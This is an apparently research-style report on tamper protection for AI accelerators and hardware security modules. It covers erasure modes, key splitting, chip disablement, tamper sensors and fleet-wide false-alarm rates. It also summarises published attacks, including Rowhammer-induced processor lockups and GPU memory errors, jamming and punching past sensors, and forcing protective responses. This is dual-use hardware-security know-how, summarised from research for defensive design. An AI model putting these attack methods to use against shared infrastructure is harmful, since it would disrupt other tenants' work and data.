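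When a PolarFire chip's supply voltage sags, the system controller that manages the chip slows its clock from 80 to 20 megahertz and raises an alarm instead of shutting down. It returns to full speed if the voltage recovers in time. The customer can treat the alarm as a sign of an attack or of a power supply problem. Microchip's *Security Mesh Distributed Defense Across Your Design* lists further responses to a break in the chip's protective mesh, including erasing only the cryptographic keys or making the chip inoperable.

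Zeroization has two modes, which Microchip's *Zeroization* calls "Like New" and "Non Recoverable". Both erase the customer's circuit design, keys and stored data. "Like New" leaves the factory's keys and settings intact, so the customer can program the chip again. "Non Recoverable" erases those as well, and the chip never works again.

The default is easy to mistake because a chip whose design leaves out Microchip's tamper component is set to "Non Recoverable", while the component itself defaults to "Like New". A customer who uses custom security settings can change the mode later only with a new master programming file, not with an update. A command through one of the chip's service connections can also start zeroization, so a customer who never checked the setting could lose the hardware along with the data.

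Two other features would suit an accelerator. When zeroization begins, the chip stores a marker that it checks every time it starts. If somebody cuts the power partway through, the chip resumes the erasure when power returns. An H100 in confidential mode gets similar protection from its wipe at startup.

When the erasure is complete, the chip issues a certificate containing its serial number, a digest of the erased memory and a random value from the user. The random value shows that the certificate is fresh. A permanently disabled chip can still deliver this certificate but does nothing else, so an operator or inspector can get evidence of the erasure from it.

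For a commercial cloud, "Like New" is the better model because the thief gets no secrets and the operator can return the accelerator to service once staff have checked it. "Non Recoverable" suits an owner who would rather lose the hardware than let an intruder run it.

### Recoverable erasure and its price

In recoverable erasure, the device erases its key, which can later be restored from a protected copy elsewhere. Luna's tamper key, the MTK, works this way. Thales' *MTK and SRK*, from the manual for an earlier generation of Lunas, explains that the module stores two pieces that it can use to rebuild the key. If both pieces are inside the module, a restart restores the key. If the customer has moved one piece to a purple hardware token, the module stays unusable after a tamper event until somebody presents the token. Thales' *SRK Menu Functions*, in the current documentation, still lists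 this procedure.

Keeping both pieces inside the module offers little protection against a thief, who can restart it too. Thales says the purpose is to alert the owner to the tampering without causing lasting inconvenience. The thief would still have to get past the module's other layers of encryption.

The simplest way to split a key K is to choose a random number R of the same length, store R on the device, and give K ⊕ R to the outside holder. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. Each piece alone is random and reveals nothing about the key, but together they restore it, because (K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K. When the alarm sounds, the device erases K and keeps R.

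An accelerator could use such a key to protect its tenants' checkpoints and the models on its local disks. After a false alarm, the operator would restore the key and the tenants could resume from their checkpoints. Restoring the key would not bring back data that was only in the HBM. That memory is apparently in plaintext on current NVIDIA hardware, so the accelerator has to overwrite it to protect it. With recoverable erasure, tenants would lose only the work done since their last checkpoint.

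The drawback is that a copy now exists outside the device, and a thief may go after that instead. A complete copy of the key is the more attractive target, because a thief can use it to decrypt stolen disks without touching the accelerator. A single piece is useless to a thief without the other one, but it is also useless to the owner if the accelerator burns out or is destroyed by an attacker. Thales' customers face the same problem when they lose the purple token. They have to send the module back to be rebuilt, and can recover only what they have backed up.

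A quorum, a minimum number of independent parties who must approve, reduces both risks. Thales lets customers divide the outside piece among several tokens. If any three of five tokens can restore the key, a thief has to steal three, and the owner can still restore the key after losing two. But getting three people to respond to a false alarm at night will take longer than getting one.

The operator also has to be able to reach the copy when it is needed. Suppose a power disturbance makes 10,000 accelerators erase their keys at once, and a technician needs one minute per accelerator to present a token. Restoring them all would take 167 hours, or about a week without a break. An automated key server could do it much faster, but an outage of that server would keep every erased accelerator out of service. An attacker who took over the server could also restore the key to an accelerator the intruder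 still controlled. The server should therefore release a key only after somebody has inspected the hardware, or at least after the accelerator has proved that its firmware is genuine.

When the owner is a suspect, who holds the copy becomes a political question. An owner who holds it can undo the erasure and keep cheating, while a foreign inspector who holds it can leave the owner's data locked after a false alarm. If each holds one of two necessary pieces, either can block the restoration, and the tenants have to wait until they agree.

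Thales also uses this kind of erasure to protect modules in transit. It can ship a Luna in a deliberately tampered state and send the token by a different route, so anyone who intercepts the package gets an unusable device. On arrival, the customer can split the key again, which makes any copy of the old token useless, including any that Thales kept. The module blocks this while it is in a tampered state, because a thief could otherwise create a new token and unlock it. The same practice could protect accelerators shipped from the factory to a data centre.

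### Permanent disablement

A cloud operator has little reason to disable a chip permanently. The case for doing so comes mainly from proposals to stop people from removing restrictions on a chip's use. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

Capacitors could store energy during normal operation and, when the sensors detect tampering, release it into critical parts of the chip at a voltage the circuits cannot withstand. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for existing accelerators because it needs only fairly simple additions around the chip and no change to the chip itself. But its effects may be hard to predict. A surge could destroy the circuits nearest the power input and leave other parts, including fused keys, readable in a laboratory. A failed component in the discharge circuit could also destroy a healthy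 accelerator without any alarm.

Antifuses would give a more precise result. Unlike an ordinary fuse, an antifuse starts disconnected, and a high voltage permanently connects it. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip and design it to work only while they have the right pattern. To restore a disabled chip, an attacker would have to repair or bypass damage all over it. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar response with microscopic fuses.

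The number of antifuses affects how fast the response can be. If each took 10 microseconds to set, setting a million of them one after another would take 10 seconds, long enough for an intruder to cut the power. Setting them in groups of 1,000 would take 10 milliseconds but require far more current at once. The response does not have to finish, because a chip with a few thousand wrong connections in essential circuits would already be useless.

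Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design, so nobody can add them to an existing accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers might need one to four years to add such changes to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work.

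The most experimental method uses a reactive material on the chip's surface, such as nanothermite, which generates intense heat when ignited. Petrie and Aarne do not say whether it would suit existing accelerators. Adding it to a finished accelerator would require at least removing the cooler, and the material would then have to survive for years on a chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

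*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a feasibility rating of medium to chips that destroy themselves when someone breaks their enclosure, and puts them one to five years away. That range probably fits the capacitors better than the antifuses, which require changes to the chip design that take a long time.

Disablement can also be reversible. Petrie proposes a licensing scheme in which thousands of small security blocks are spread through the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation. A block generates a fresh random number, and an outside authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Without a current licence, the block prevents its operation from running. To bypass the scheme, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks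 start without a valid licence whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs the accelerator cannot use it until new licences arrive. An honest owner who loses power must also wait for new licences, but the chip works again once they arrive.

For shared hardware, reversible disablement is therefore a better choice than permanent disablement unless the attacker is close to defeating the blocks.

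### Explosive destruction

In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, Mehmet (2025) proposed the cruder method of destroying the chip with a small explosive charge. Mehmet, who works on hardware security for AI, reported eight tests on an NVIDIA P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

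Mehmet nevertheless calls the method reliable because the explosives have a long industrial record and destroy the chip when properly placed. The industrial record shows that the charge will go off when it should, but in three of the eight tests this was not enough to destroy the GPU. The final test succeeded, but each arrangement is listed only once, and a tester would need 299 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a method works at least 99 percent of the time. The listed outcomes also describe only the processor chip, not the memory stacks beside it, which hold the model's weights. Later accelerators have different packages and coolers, so results from a P100 may not apply to them.

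Even if the method can be made to work, the legal and safety obstacles are serious. The tests were done at a specialist facility with government permits and licensed staff. Mehmet acknowledges that a real installation would need permits for storage, handling and transport, as well as transport tests, trained staff, safe maintenance procedures, containment, and a disposal plan. The talk describes the approach as suitable for immediate deployment, but leaves building and certifying the containment to future work.

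All of this is harder in an occupied data centre. Accelerators fail often, and technicians replace them in narrow aisles beside other tenants' machines. Each replacement would involve handling an explosive device, possibly one with a faulty sensor. Even a contained blast could spray coolant or metal fragments over neighbouring servers, or set off the fire alarm and empty the building. Tenants far from the attack would lose service while the authorities investigated. The operator would also need its insurer, its landlord and the fire service to accept explosives in thousands of machines.

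The strongest objection to explosives is that an attacker could set them off. When an attacker forces an accelerator to erase its keys, honest users lose work and perhaps data, but a forced explosion could injure staff. That risk is very hard to justify in a building where people work, and reactive materials raise the same concern on a smaller scale. Capacitors and antifuses can disable the chip just as permanently without an explosion.

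### What destruction adds once the keys are gone

If the purpose is to protect secrets, destroying the chip adds little once erasure has succeeded. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for a design in which data arrives encrypted, is decrypted only inside the accelerator, and is encrypted again before it reaches any memory that the host can access. In a facility built this way, erasing the keys makes all data outside the accelerator unreadable to an intruder. Only the contents of the HBM and any key fused into the chip, both inside the accelerator package, remain readable. Overwriting the HBM and blowing the remaining fuses eliminates both.

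Mehmet argues that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization, because an intruder with unlimited time could study a zeroized chip and extract what is left. This is a fair point if the erasure fails halfway or misses a copy of a key. Destruction would also keep the intruder from learning the chip's design, but this matters little for a commercial accelerator, since the intruder can buy another one.

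Destruction usually depends on the same sensors as erasure, so neither response begins if those sensors miss the attack. Destruction also removes evidence. A chip that has erased itself may still provide a certificate like the PolarFire's, along with a log that helps investigators determine whether the alarm was false. A pulverised chip can provide neither, and nobody can return it to service if the alarm was false.

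If the purpose is to prevent misuse, the argument for going beyond erasure is much stronger, because a thief can load other software on an erased accelerator. But antifuses spread through the chip would already prevent that, and blowing the chip apart would add only protection against repair. An attacker who needs thousands of working accelerators would have to repair each one separately in a laboratory, which would probably cost more than buying chips elsewhere. Physical destruction is therefore hard to justify for either purpose, except perhaps as a stopgap for existing chips, which cannot be given antifuses. Even for those chips, over-voltage from capacitors would be the safer option to test first.

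## Tamper sensors and false alarms

Erasure, disablement and destruction all begin with a sensor reading. The sensor only measures a resistance, a temperature or the echo of a radio signal, so the designer has to decide how large a change counts as an attack.

### Wire meshes and capacitance

The usual enclosure sensor is a mesh of fine conductive tracks around the protected circuit board. A circuit inside measures the resistance of the tracks, which changes sharply if a drill cuts one or joins two. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) compare two commercial versions in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. IBM's HSMs use a flexible plastic envelope with tracks on four layers, at most 300 micrometres apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout differs from device to device, so an attacker can't learn it by dismantling another unit. HP's Atalla module has a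 coarser mesh, with tracks a millimetre wide, in two covers pressed tightly against the board. Prying the covers apart releases the pressure and opens several electrical contacts.

The circuit cannot distinguish a track broken by a drill from one broken by vibration in a delivery van. Heat can also cause false alarms. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so warming a copper mesh by 40 °C raises its resistance by about 16 percent. A circuit that detects small changes in resistance has to correct for temperature, while one that detects only complete breaks does not. The circuit needs to detect small changes because an attacker may bypass a section of track with a resistor of the same value.

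Capacitance is harder to imitate. Two conductors separated by an insulator can store a small electric charge, and the amount depends on their size, spacing and surroundings. Immler and colleagues built a cover with two layers of electrodes that cross at 256 points, and measured differences of a few femtofarads (millionths of a billionth of a farad). The sensor is so sensitive that it needs a grounded metal shield on both sides. It stops working if the shield loses its ground connection, so a loose ground wire could look like an attack.

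### Radio waves inside a server

A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead put two antennas inside a metal server case and measured how radio waves travelled between them at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz. The waves bounce around the case, so inserting a metal object changes the measurements. The system raises an alarm when they differ too much from a reference recorded while the server was known to be intact.

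Fans and heat alter the pattern too. The readings jumped when the researchers plugged in the server and the power supply's fans started, and again when the main fans came on. They also rose and fell with the load on the processors. To reduce these effects, the researchers recorded 300 normal readings under varying loads and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most.

A robot then spent ten days pushing a needle one millimetre thick into the running server through 117 holes, while the processors alternated between idle and full load. The researchers set the threshold so that no normal reading counted as an attack. At that setting, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 holes, and radio chips costing less than five dollars each detected it at 90 to 108. All 117 holes were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and the test left out about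 50 others.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, set the threshold in the same way for a desktop computer and a needle 0.3 millimetres thick. The system detected every insertion with 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, but missed 77 percent with 20 megahertz, which would interfere less with other radio equipment. They then added a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, and tried 50 random settings. At one of the frequencies they tested, the system missed between 36 and 70 percent of insertions, depending on the setting. They also report that a well-chosen setting makes the readings less sensitive to fans.

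Someone outside the case could try to jam the radio signal. Staat and colleagues point out that jamming would trigger the tamper response, and conclude that the attacker gains nothing. That holds for a thief, but a saboteur could trigger the response this way without opening the case, if the jamming signal is strong enough to get through the metal.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

An enclosure can contain a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose tiny manufacturing variations act as a fingerprint. Each time the device starts, it measures these variations in the enclosure's walls and calculates a key from them, so there is no stored key to steal.

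Drilling changes the measurements, but so does temperature, so the calculation has to correct small errors. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues explain in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) that a method that corrects the effects of temperature may also correct those of a drill. Their coding scheme aims to correct ordinary errors while leaving an attacker who has drilled a hole with at least 100 bits of the key to guess.

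In their data, temperature shifted the measurements far more than random noise did. The enclosure makes 128 measurements in about 50 milliseconds, and random noise has a standard deviation of 129 points on the measurement scale. If the device monitored itself continuously and the noise followed a bell curve exactly, a threshold of about 950 points would produce only one false alarm in a hundred years. But warming the enclosure from 20 to 60 °C shifted most measurements by up to 700 points and some by as much as 1,500, even after the researchers had subtracted shifts shared by whole groups of electrodes. A threshold based only on random noise would therefore cause a false alarm the first time the enclosure became that hot.

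With a PUF, such an error need not be permanent. An undamaged enclosure that is too hot to produce the right key should produce it again after cooling down, unless the device has blown its fuses in the meantime. But such an enclosure also needs faster sensors while the device is running, like those in the designs that *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes, and these sensors can give false alarms too.

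### Temperature, voltage, light and radiation

Other sensors detect conditions that help an attacker or suggest an attack. Cold makes a cold-boot attack easier. A brief voltage disturbance can make a chip skip a security check. Light inside a sealed case suggests that somebody has opened it, and radiation may come from an X-ray machine an intruder is using to find the mesh's tracks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests measuring how fast the temperature changes.

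All of these have innocent causes, such as a failed fan, a worn-out power supply, or a technician opening the wrong case. IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* describes an older card designed to detect radiation and changes in temperature and voltage. IBM tells owners that its later 4769 card has no X-ray sensor. That makes the card easier to take through an airport, but it also means the card can't detect an attacker's X-ray machine.

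Stricter certification can add ways for a module to erase its keys by accident. Immler and colleagues compared two versions of HP's Atalla module, one certified at level 3 of the FIPS 140-2 standard and the other at level 4. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erases its keys when the temperature leaves a certain range.

### Batteries and monitoring without power

An HSM that keeps its keys in battery-backed memory has to monitor for tampering even when it is unplugged. Staat and colleagues argue that it must treat any loss of power to its monitoring system as tampering, because somebody could have altered that system while it was off. An empty battery therefore triggers the same response as an attack.

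The battery also limits how well the device can detect tampering. Two coin cells of the size IBM uses hold about 6 watt-hours, which over five years allows an average of only 140 microwatts for the sensors and memory together. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue that such low power is incompatible with sensitive measurement, and prefer physical unclonable functions (PUFs) because they need no battery.

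An accelerator has less to protect while it is off, since its HBM soon loses its contents. Only its stored keys, and perhaps a restriction on its use, still need protection. A PUF could protect the keys without a battery, because damage to the enclosure would make them unavailable. Permanently disabling a chip at the moment of tampering would still require stored power.

### How shipping and maintenance kill an HSM

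IBM's cryptographic cards respond more severely to a tamper alarm than the Thales modules, which keep their keys by default. Each IBM card leaves the factory with a key that proves it is genuine, and cannot work without it. IBM (2021) warns in its installation manual for the 4769 that if "tampering or accident" triggers any sensor, the card erases this key and becomes permanently unusable. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes the same response for the newer 4770 and adds that the protection is active from the time of manufacture.

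Immler and colleagues note that temperatures and vibration during transport often exceed what a device is designed for, which makes false alarms more likely. IBM packs its 4769 card in foam with bags of insulating gel, and recommends the same packing when the card will travel in an aircraft's hold or sit in a parked car.

The documented limits vary considerably between devices. The limits for the IBM 4764 and 4765 come from IBM's *POWER7 information* and *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)*, and Garb and colleagues cite the limit for the HP Atalla.

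| Device | Documented temperature limits | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4764 | −15 to 60 °C in shipping | Sensors may trip and permanently disable the card |
| IBM 4765 | About −38 to 90 °C at any time | The card is permanently disabled |
| IBM 4769 | −34 to 60 °C in shipping, 1 to 60 °C in storage, 5 to 40 °C in use | If a sensor trips, the card is permanently disabled |
| HP Atalla Ax160 | −20 to 100 °C | Tamper event |
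| Thales Luna K7 | −2 to 80 °C | The module halts but keeps its keys |

Shipping limits are usually conservative. A 4765 survives up to about 90 °C, so a van that reaches 65 °C would not normally disable it. IBM also gives humidity and air pressure limits for the 4764.

Changing the batteries is riskier. The 4769 gives a warning when its batteries fall below 2.75 volts, and they count as dead below 2.0 volts. To replace them, a technician has to take the card out of the server, power it through a USB cable, check that a green light is on, and insert both new cells the right way round before unplugging the cable. If the cable comes loose while the batteries are out, the card becomes unusable. IBM does not sell a kit for the job. The 4765's batteries also keep it running outside the server, so if its circuits touch a metal surface, the short circuit can lower the voltage enough to count as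 tampering.

Thales's Luna card has a milder version of the same problem. The accidents that can trip its decommission pins can also trigger a false signal that the server case has been opened, and customers cannot turn off the input that receives it. Thales recommends that staff wear a grounded wrist strap and handle the card only by its edges or metal bracket. A business with a few dozen HSMs can manage such precautions, but a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need to train every technician and would still have accidents.

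### What is harder on an accelerator

The IBM 4769 gives off at most about 23 watts of heat, while a modern accelerator can give off up to 1,200. With current materials, it is not practical to put a mesh directly between an accelerator chip and its cooler. The cover that Immler and colleagues built contains about 130 micrometres of plastic and adhesive. If these layers conducted heat as well as ordinary plastic, a 16-square-centimetre chip giving off 1,200 watts through them would be almost 500 °C hotter than its cooler.

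The enclosure therefore has to surround the cooler too, while letting air or liquid through. *Technical Options* suggests passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. Each design adds possible causes of false alarms, such as dust collecting in the foam or a hose shifting when a pump starts. Water absorbs radio waves strongly at the frequencies Staat and colleagues used, so their results from an air-cooled server may not apply to a liquid-cooled rack.

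Changes in load are also much larger. Staat and colleagues varied the temperature of two ordinary processors by a little over 20 °C, which was enough to shift the radio readings. In a large training job, thousands of accelerators may go from idle to full power together, changing temperature, fan or pump speed and supply voltage at once. A tenant could also cause such voltage swings on purpose.

Accelerators also break down often, as Meta's training run showed, and need repairs. A potted mesh cannot be opened and resealed. A radio system can record a new reference after a repair, but someone has to confirm that the repaired machine is intact, or the new reference may include an intruder's device. Technicians need a way to switch off the alarm while they work. If they open 5,000 enclosures a year and forget to switch off the alarm 1% of the time, they will cause 50 false alarms a year. But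 an insider who can switch off the alarm can open the enclosure undetected. *Technical Options* suggests installing spare accelerators inside an enclosure so that it can stay closed when a few fail.

### No published false-alarm rate

*Technical Options* sets out FlexHEG, a plan for checking how people use AI chips, and lists "infrequent false positives" as one of its 25 design goals. It gives no rate for them, although it suggests figures for cost, with 1 to 2 percent as a rough limit in ordinary use. There seems to be no published rate for HSMs either. IBM and Thales both warn of accidental triggers without saying how often they happen.

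The radio experiments do not fill the gap. Both teams set the threshold just above the largest normal reading they had recorded, which guaranteed zero false alarms. Even if Staat and colleagues had fixed the threshold in advance, ten days on one server would be too short a test to show that false alarms are rare. A test with no false alarms in *T* device-years shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* per device-year. For ten days, that limit is about 110 false alarms a year. To show that a device gives no more than one false alarm in a hundred years, a manufacturer would need about 300 device-years without any, for example from 300 devices running for a year. That is a modest test for a company that sells thousands of devices, but the devices would need to go through the same repairs, load changes and cooling faults as in a data centre.

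### How false alarms add up across a fleet

Without a published rate, a calculation has to rely on illustrative inputs. Take again a rate of one false alarm per device in a hundred years, which would be excellent for a single HSM, and an operator with 100,000 accelerators:

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false alarms a year, or about 2.7 a day.

Suppose also that real tampering happens once per million device-years. The operator would then face one real attack every ten years, during which it would also have 10,000 false alarms. If *r* is the yearly rate of real attacks per device, *d* the probability of detecting one, and *f* the yearly rate of false alarms per device, the probability that an alarm is real is

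*rd* / (*rd* + *f*).

With *d* close to 1, this gives about one in 10,000. Making the sensor more sensitive would hardly help, because *d* cannot exceed 1. Only a lower false-alarm rate or a more dangerous environment changes the result much:

| False alarms per device | False alarms a year among 100,000 devices | Share of alarms that are real, with one attack per million device-years | The same, with one attack per 10,000 device-years |
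|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in 100 years | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| One in 10,000 years | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| One in a million years | 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 99 in 100 |

Nobody knows how often accelerators are attacked, and the rate surely differs from place to place. A data centre that holds a leading company's newest model is a better target than one that renders films. But most of an operator's alarms would be false unless its sensors were remarkably good or its attackers very determined. If every alarm permanently disabled an accelerator, a fleet with the rates assumed above would lose 1 percent of its chips a year to false alarms.

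Other evidence can greatly change the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose every real attack involves an unexplained opening of the server room door, but only one false alarm in 1,000 coincides with one. An alarm that coincides with an unexplained opening would then have about a one in 11 chance of being real, up from one in 10,000. This check would miss an insider with a legitimate reason to be in the room, and the accelerator itself usually has no access to the door records.

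### Requiring several sensors to agree

*Technical Options* proposes a network of sensors, each able to trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one of them. The cost is that every sensor adds its own false alarms. If each of *n* sensors has a probability *p* of a false alarm in a given period, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one gives a false alarm is

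1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about *np* when *p* is small. A voting rule instead requires at least *k* of the *n* sensors to agree. The probability of a false alarm is then

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* sensors out of *n*. For small *p* this is about C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Replacing *p* with the probability that a sensor detects a real attack gives the probability that the whole system detects it.

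The table uses an example fleet of 100,000 devices with five sensors each. Each sensor gives one false alarm in a hundred years and detects 90 percent of attacks, and the sensors' votes have to fall within the same second. In the third column, 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that trips all five at once.

| Rule | False alarms in the fleet, all independent | False alarms in the fleet, 1 percent shared | Attacks detected |
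|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 5,000 a year | About 5,000 a year | 99.999 percent |
| Two of five | One in about 300,000 years | 10 a year | 99.95 percent |
| Three of five | Practically never | 10 a year | 99.1 percent |

Even when some causes are shared, voting reduces false alarms from 5,000 a year to 10. The figure of one in 300,000 years holds only if the causes are independent, and requiring a third vote would not reduce the remaining 10.

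A cooling failure is a typical shared cause of false alarms. When a pump stops, the temperature sensor trips, the resistance of the mesh rises, the capacitances drift, and the fans speed up and disturb the radio readings. All four sensors correctly detect a fault, but it isn't an attack. The same pump may also cool a whole rack of 72 accelerators. An average of ten false alarms a year among 100,000 accelerators could then mean one event every seven years that hits every accelerator in a rack. Batteries bought in the same month could also run down together.

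The detection figures also assume that the sensors are independent, and that assumption is even weaker here. A careful intruder who drills one small hole may disturb the mesh but not the temperature, voltage or radiation sensor. If the system has only those four sensors, a rule that requires two votes would miss the drilling. Voting works only among sensors that react to the same attack, and it works best if their false alarms have different causes. A mesh circuit that looks only for broken tracks and a radio system would make a reasonable pair, because heat disturbs the radio but shouldn't break a track, and a cracked track barely affects the radio. An attacker can also target the voting rule itself. If two of three sensors have to agree, disabling any two prevents the response, unless the system counts a silent sensor as a vote for tampering. In that case, two faulty sensors could also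 trigger the response.

### How long a device can wait for confirmation

Detecting an intrusion, confirming it with a second reading or a second sensor, and responding must together take less time than the intruder needs. Overwriting an H100's memory takes at least 24 milliseconds, and one complete measurement of the enclosure that Garb and colleagues studied takes 50 milliseconds. The radio system is slower, taking 250 milliseconds per reading with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap radio chips. Staat and colleagues averaged ten readings, which would take 2.5 or 7 seconds, but they had not tried to make either device faster.

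Immler and colleagues designed a cover whose outer surface is 7.4 millimetres above the circuit board. A drill advancing at one millimetre a second would take about seven seconds to reach the board, long enough for the device to repeat a 50-millisecond measurement more than a hundred times. A steel punch moving at one metre a second would cross the gap in about 7 milliseconds, before the device had completed a single measurement. An intruder would be unlikely to read any secrets with the punch, but might smash the circuit that triggers the erasure and then be free to work slowly.

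Repeated measurement is good at removing random noise, such as a single reading disturbed by electrical interference. It doesn't help with a cooling failure, because the enclosure will still be hot seven seconds later. The device could check whether neighbouring devices are hot too, which would point to a shared cause, but an intruder could produce the same pattern by turning off the cooling pump.

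In Immler and colleagues' design, a protected system erases its secrets when a monitoring circuit raises an alarm. The circuit also sends a continuous signal whose frequency varies unpredictably, which is meant to expose any sudden attempt to disable the circuit. Since destroying the circuit no longer prevents the erasure, it can take longer to confirm a doubtful reading. However, if the circuit breaks down on its own, the system would erase its secrets even though no one had attacked it.

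## How a tenant's workload can set off a protective response

An ordinary program can cause some of the faults that designers treat as signs of a physical attack or a broken part. Researchers have used software to cause such faults on a processor, a graphics card and a reconfigurable chip. A designer who assumes that no program can cause a certain fault sees little risk in a drastic response to it, but a tenant who can cause that fault can use the response to stop everyone else's work.

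Protective responses forced by a tenant's workload deserve particular attention on shared accelerators because a co-tenant needs only an account, can attack from another country, and can try again after each failure. A burglar has to enter the building, and a dishonest technician may be recorded on camera.

### How a program locked an Intel processor

The earliest of these cases, from 2017, involves a desktop processor. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. The processor encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory chips. It also keeps a tree of cryptographic checksums, with the root stored inside the processor, and checks data against the tree whenever it reads that data back. A mismatch means the data changed while it was outside the processor.

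SGX prevents other software from writing to an enclave, so Intel assumed that only a physical attacker could cause a mismatch. The processor therefore responded to a mismatch by locking its memory controller, which froze the whole machine until somebody switched it off and on again.

In *SGX-Bomb*, Jang, Lee and colleagues showed that an unprivileged program could cause the mismatch through Rowhammer. Rapidly accessing one row of memory cells makes charge leak from the rows next to it, and if enough leaks, a bit flips. The researchers' program ran in an enclave and disturbed that enclave's own memory, so it didn't need to break into anyone else's. When it read the damaged data, the processor detected the mismatch and locked.

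The memory normally refreshes every cell once every 64 milliseconds. At that default setting, the fastest lock took 283 seconds. The researchers then lengthened the interval to imitate more vulnerable memory:

| Time between refreshes | Fastest lock |
|---|---|
| 64 milliseconds (default) | 283 seconds |
| 128 milliseconds | 30 seconds |
| 256 milliseconds | 4 seconds |
| 503 milliseconds (the longest possible) | 1 second |

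These are the shortest times they observed, on one computer with one type of memory, and times varied between attempts. But even an hour-long attack would be practical for someone who rents a server by the day.

The locked machine ignored its keyboard and network. Pressing the reset button did not trigger a normal reset. Instead, after about five seconds, the motherboard cut the power completely and started the machine again. On a cloud server, every tenant would have lost unsaved work. Jang and colleagues add that some popular in-memory databases need more than an hour to return to full speed after a restart. At the time, Amazon's cloud service guaranteed 99.95 percent uptime, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

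Locking the processor with Rowhammer was also easier than taking over the machine. A takeover usually requires flipping a particular bit, such as one that controls access to memory, but an attacker could lock the processor by flipping any bit in the enclave region, which could be as large as 128 megabytes.

Intel told Jang and colleagues that vulnerable memory was the cause, and they agreed that SGX itself was not at fault. Vulnerable memory explains why the bit flipped, but not why one program's damaged data had to stop everyone's work. The researchers suggested disabling only SGX after a failed check, so that programs outside enclaves could continue. They also suggested giving each enclave its own checksum tree, so that the processor could remove only the affected enclave. They acknowledged that the more selective designs would make the hardware more expensive and cause some false alarms.

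### How a program caused memory errors on a GPU

*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA graphics card, an RTX A6000 workstation model that some cloud providers also rent out. The card uses GDDR6 memory, which sits on separate chips around the processor, instead of HBM. With error correction off, the attack flipped eight bits across four banks, which are sections of a memory chip. A single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Error correction stopped this attack because it repairs any single wrong bit in a small block of data.

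That protection held for about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, disturbed the same model of card much more intensely and found about 14,300 flipped bits per bank, compared with two in the earlier work. With so many flips, two sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. Error correction can detect such a pair but not repair it, which results in an uncorrectable memory error.

With error correction on, the researchers caused 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks, at about one day per bank, or roughly one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card, which then needed a reset. If a cloud server takes 0.3 hours to return to service, as an earlier study of GPU failures found, the share of time lost is

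0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23 percent,

or about five and a half hours a day. This is an estimate, since the researchers ran these tests on their own card with no other tenants. They estimated that an A5000, the most vulnerable model they tested, would suffer an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code, which would allow less skilled attackers to try it.

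The card's response also came too late to stop a determined attacker, because programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the card detected an error. Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the corrupted data in that time to take control of the host computer, if the host did not restrict the GPU's access to its memory. Honest tenants would then lose their work without being protected from the attack.

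Error correction is still worth having, because without it the same flips silently corrupt data. A tenant can recover from a crash by loading a checkpoint, but may not notice a corrupted model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. Turning it on slows AI work on an A6000 by 3 to 10 percent, according to *GPUHammer*.

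### How a workload can get a card condemned

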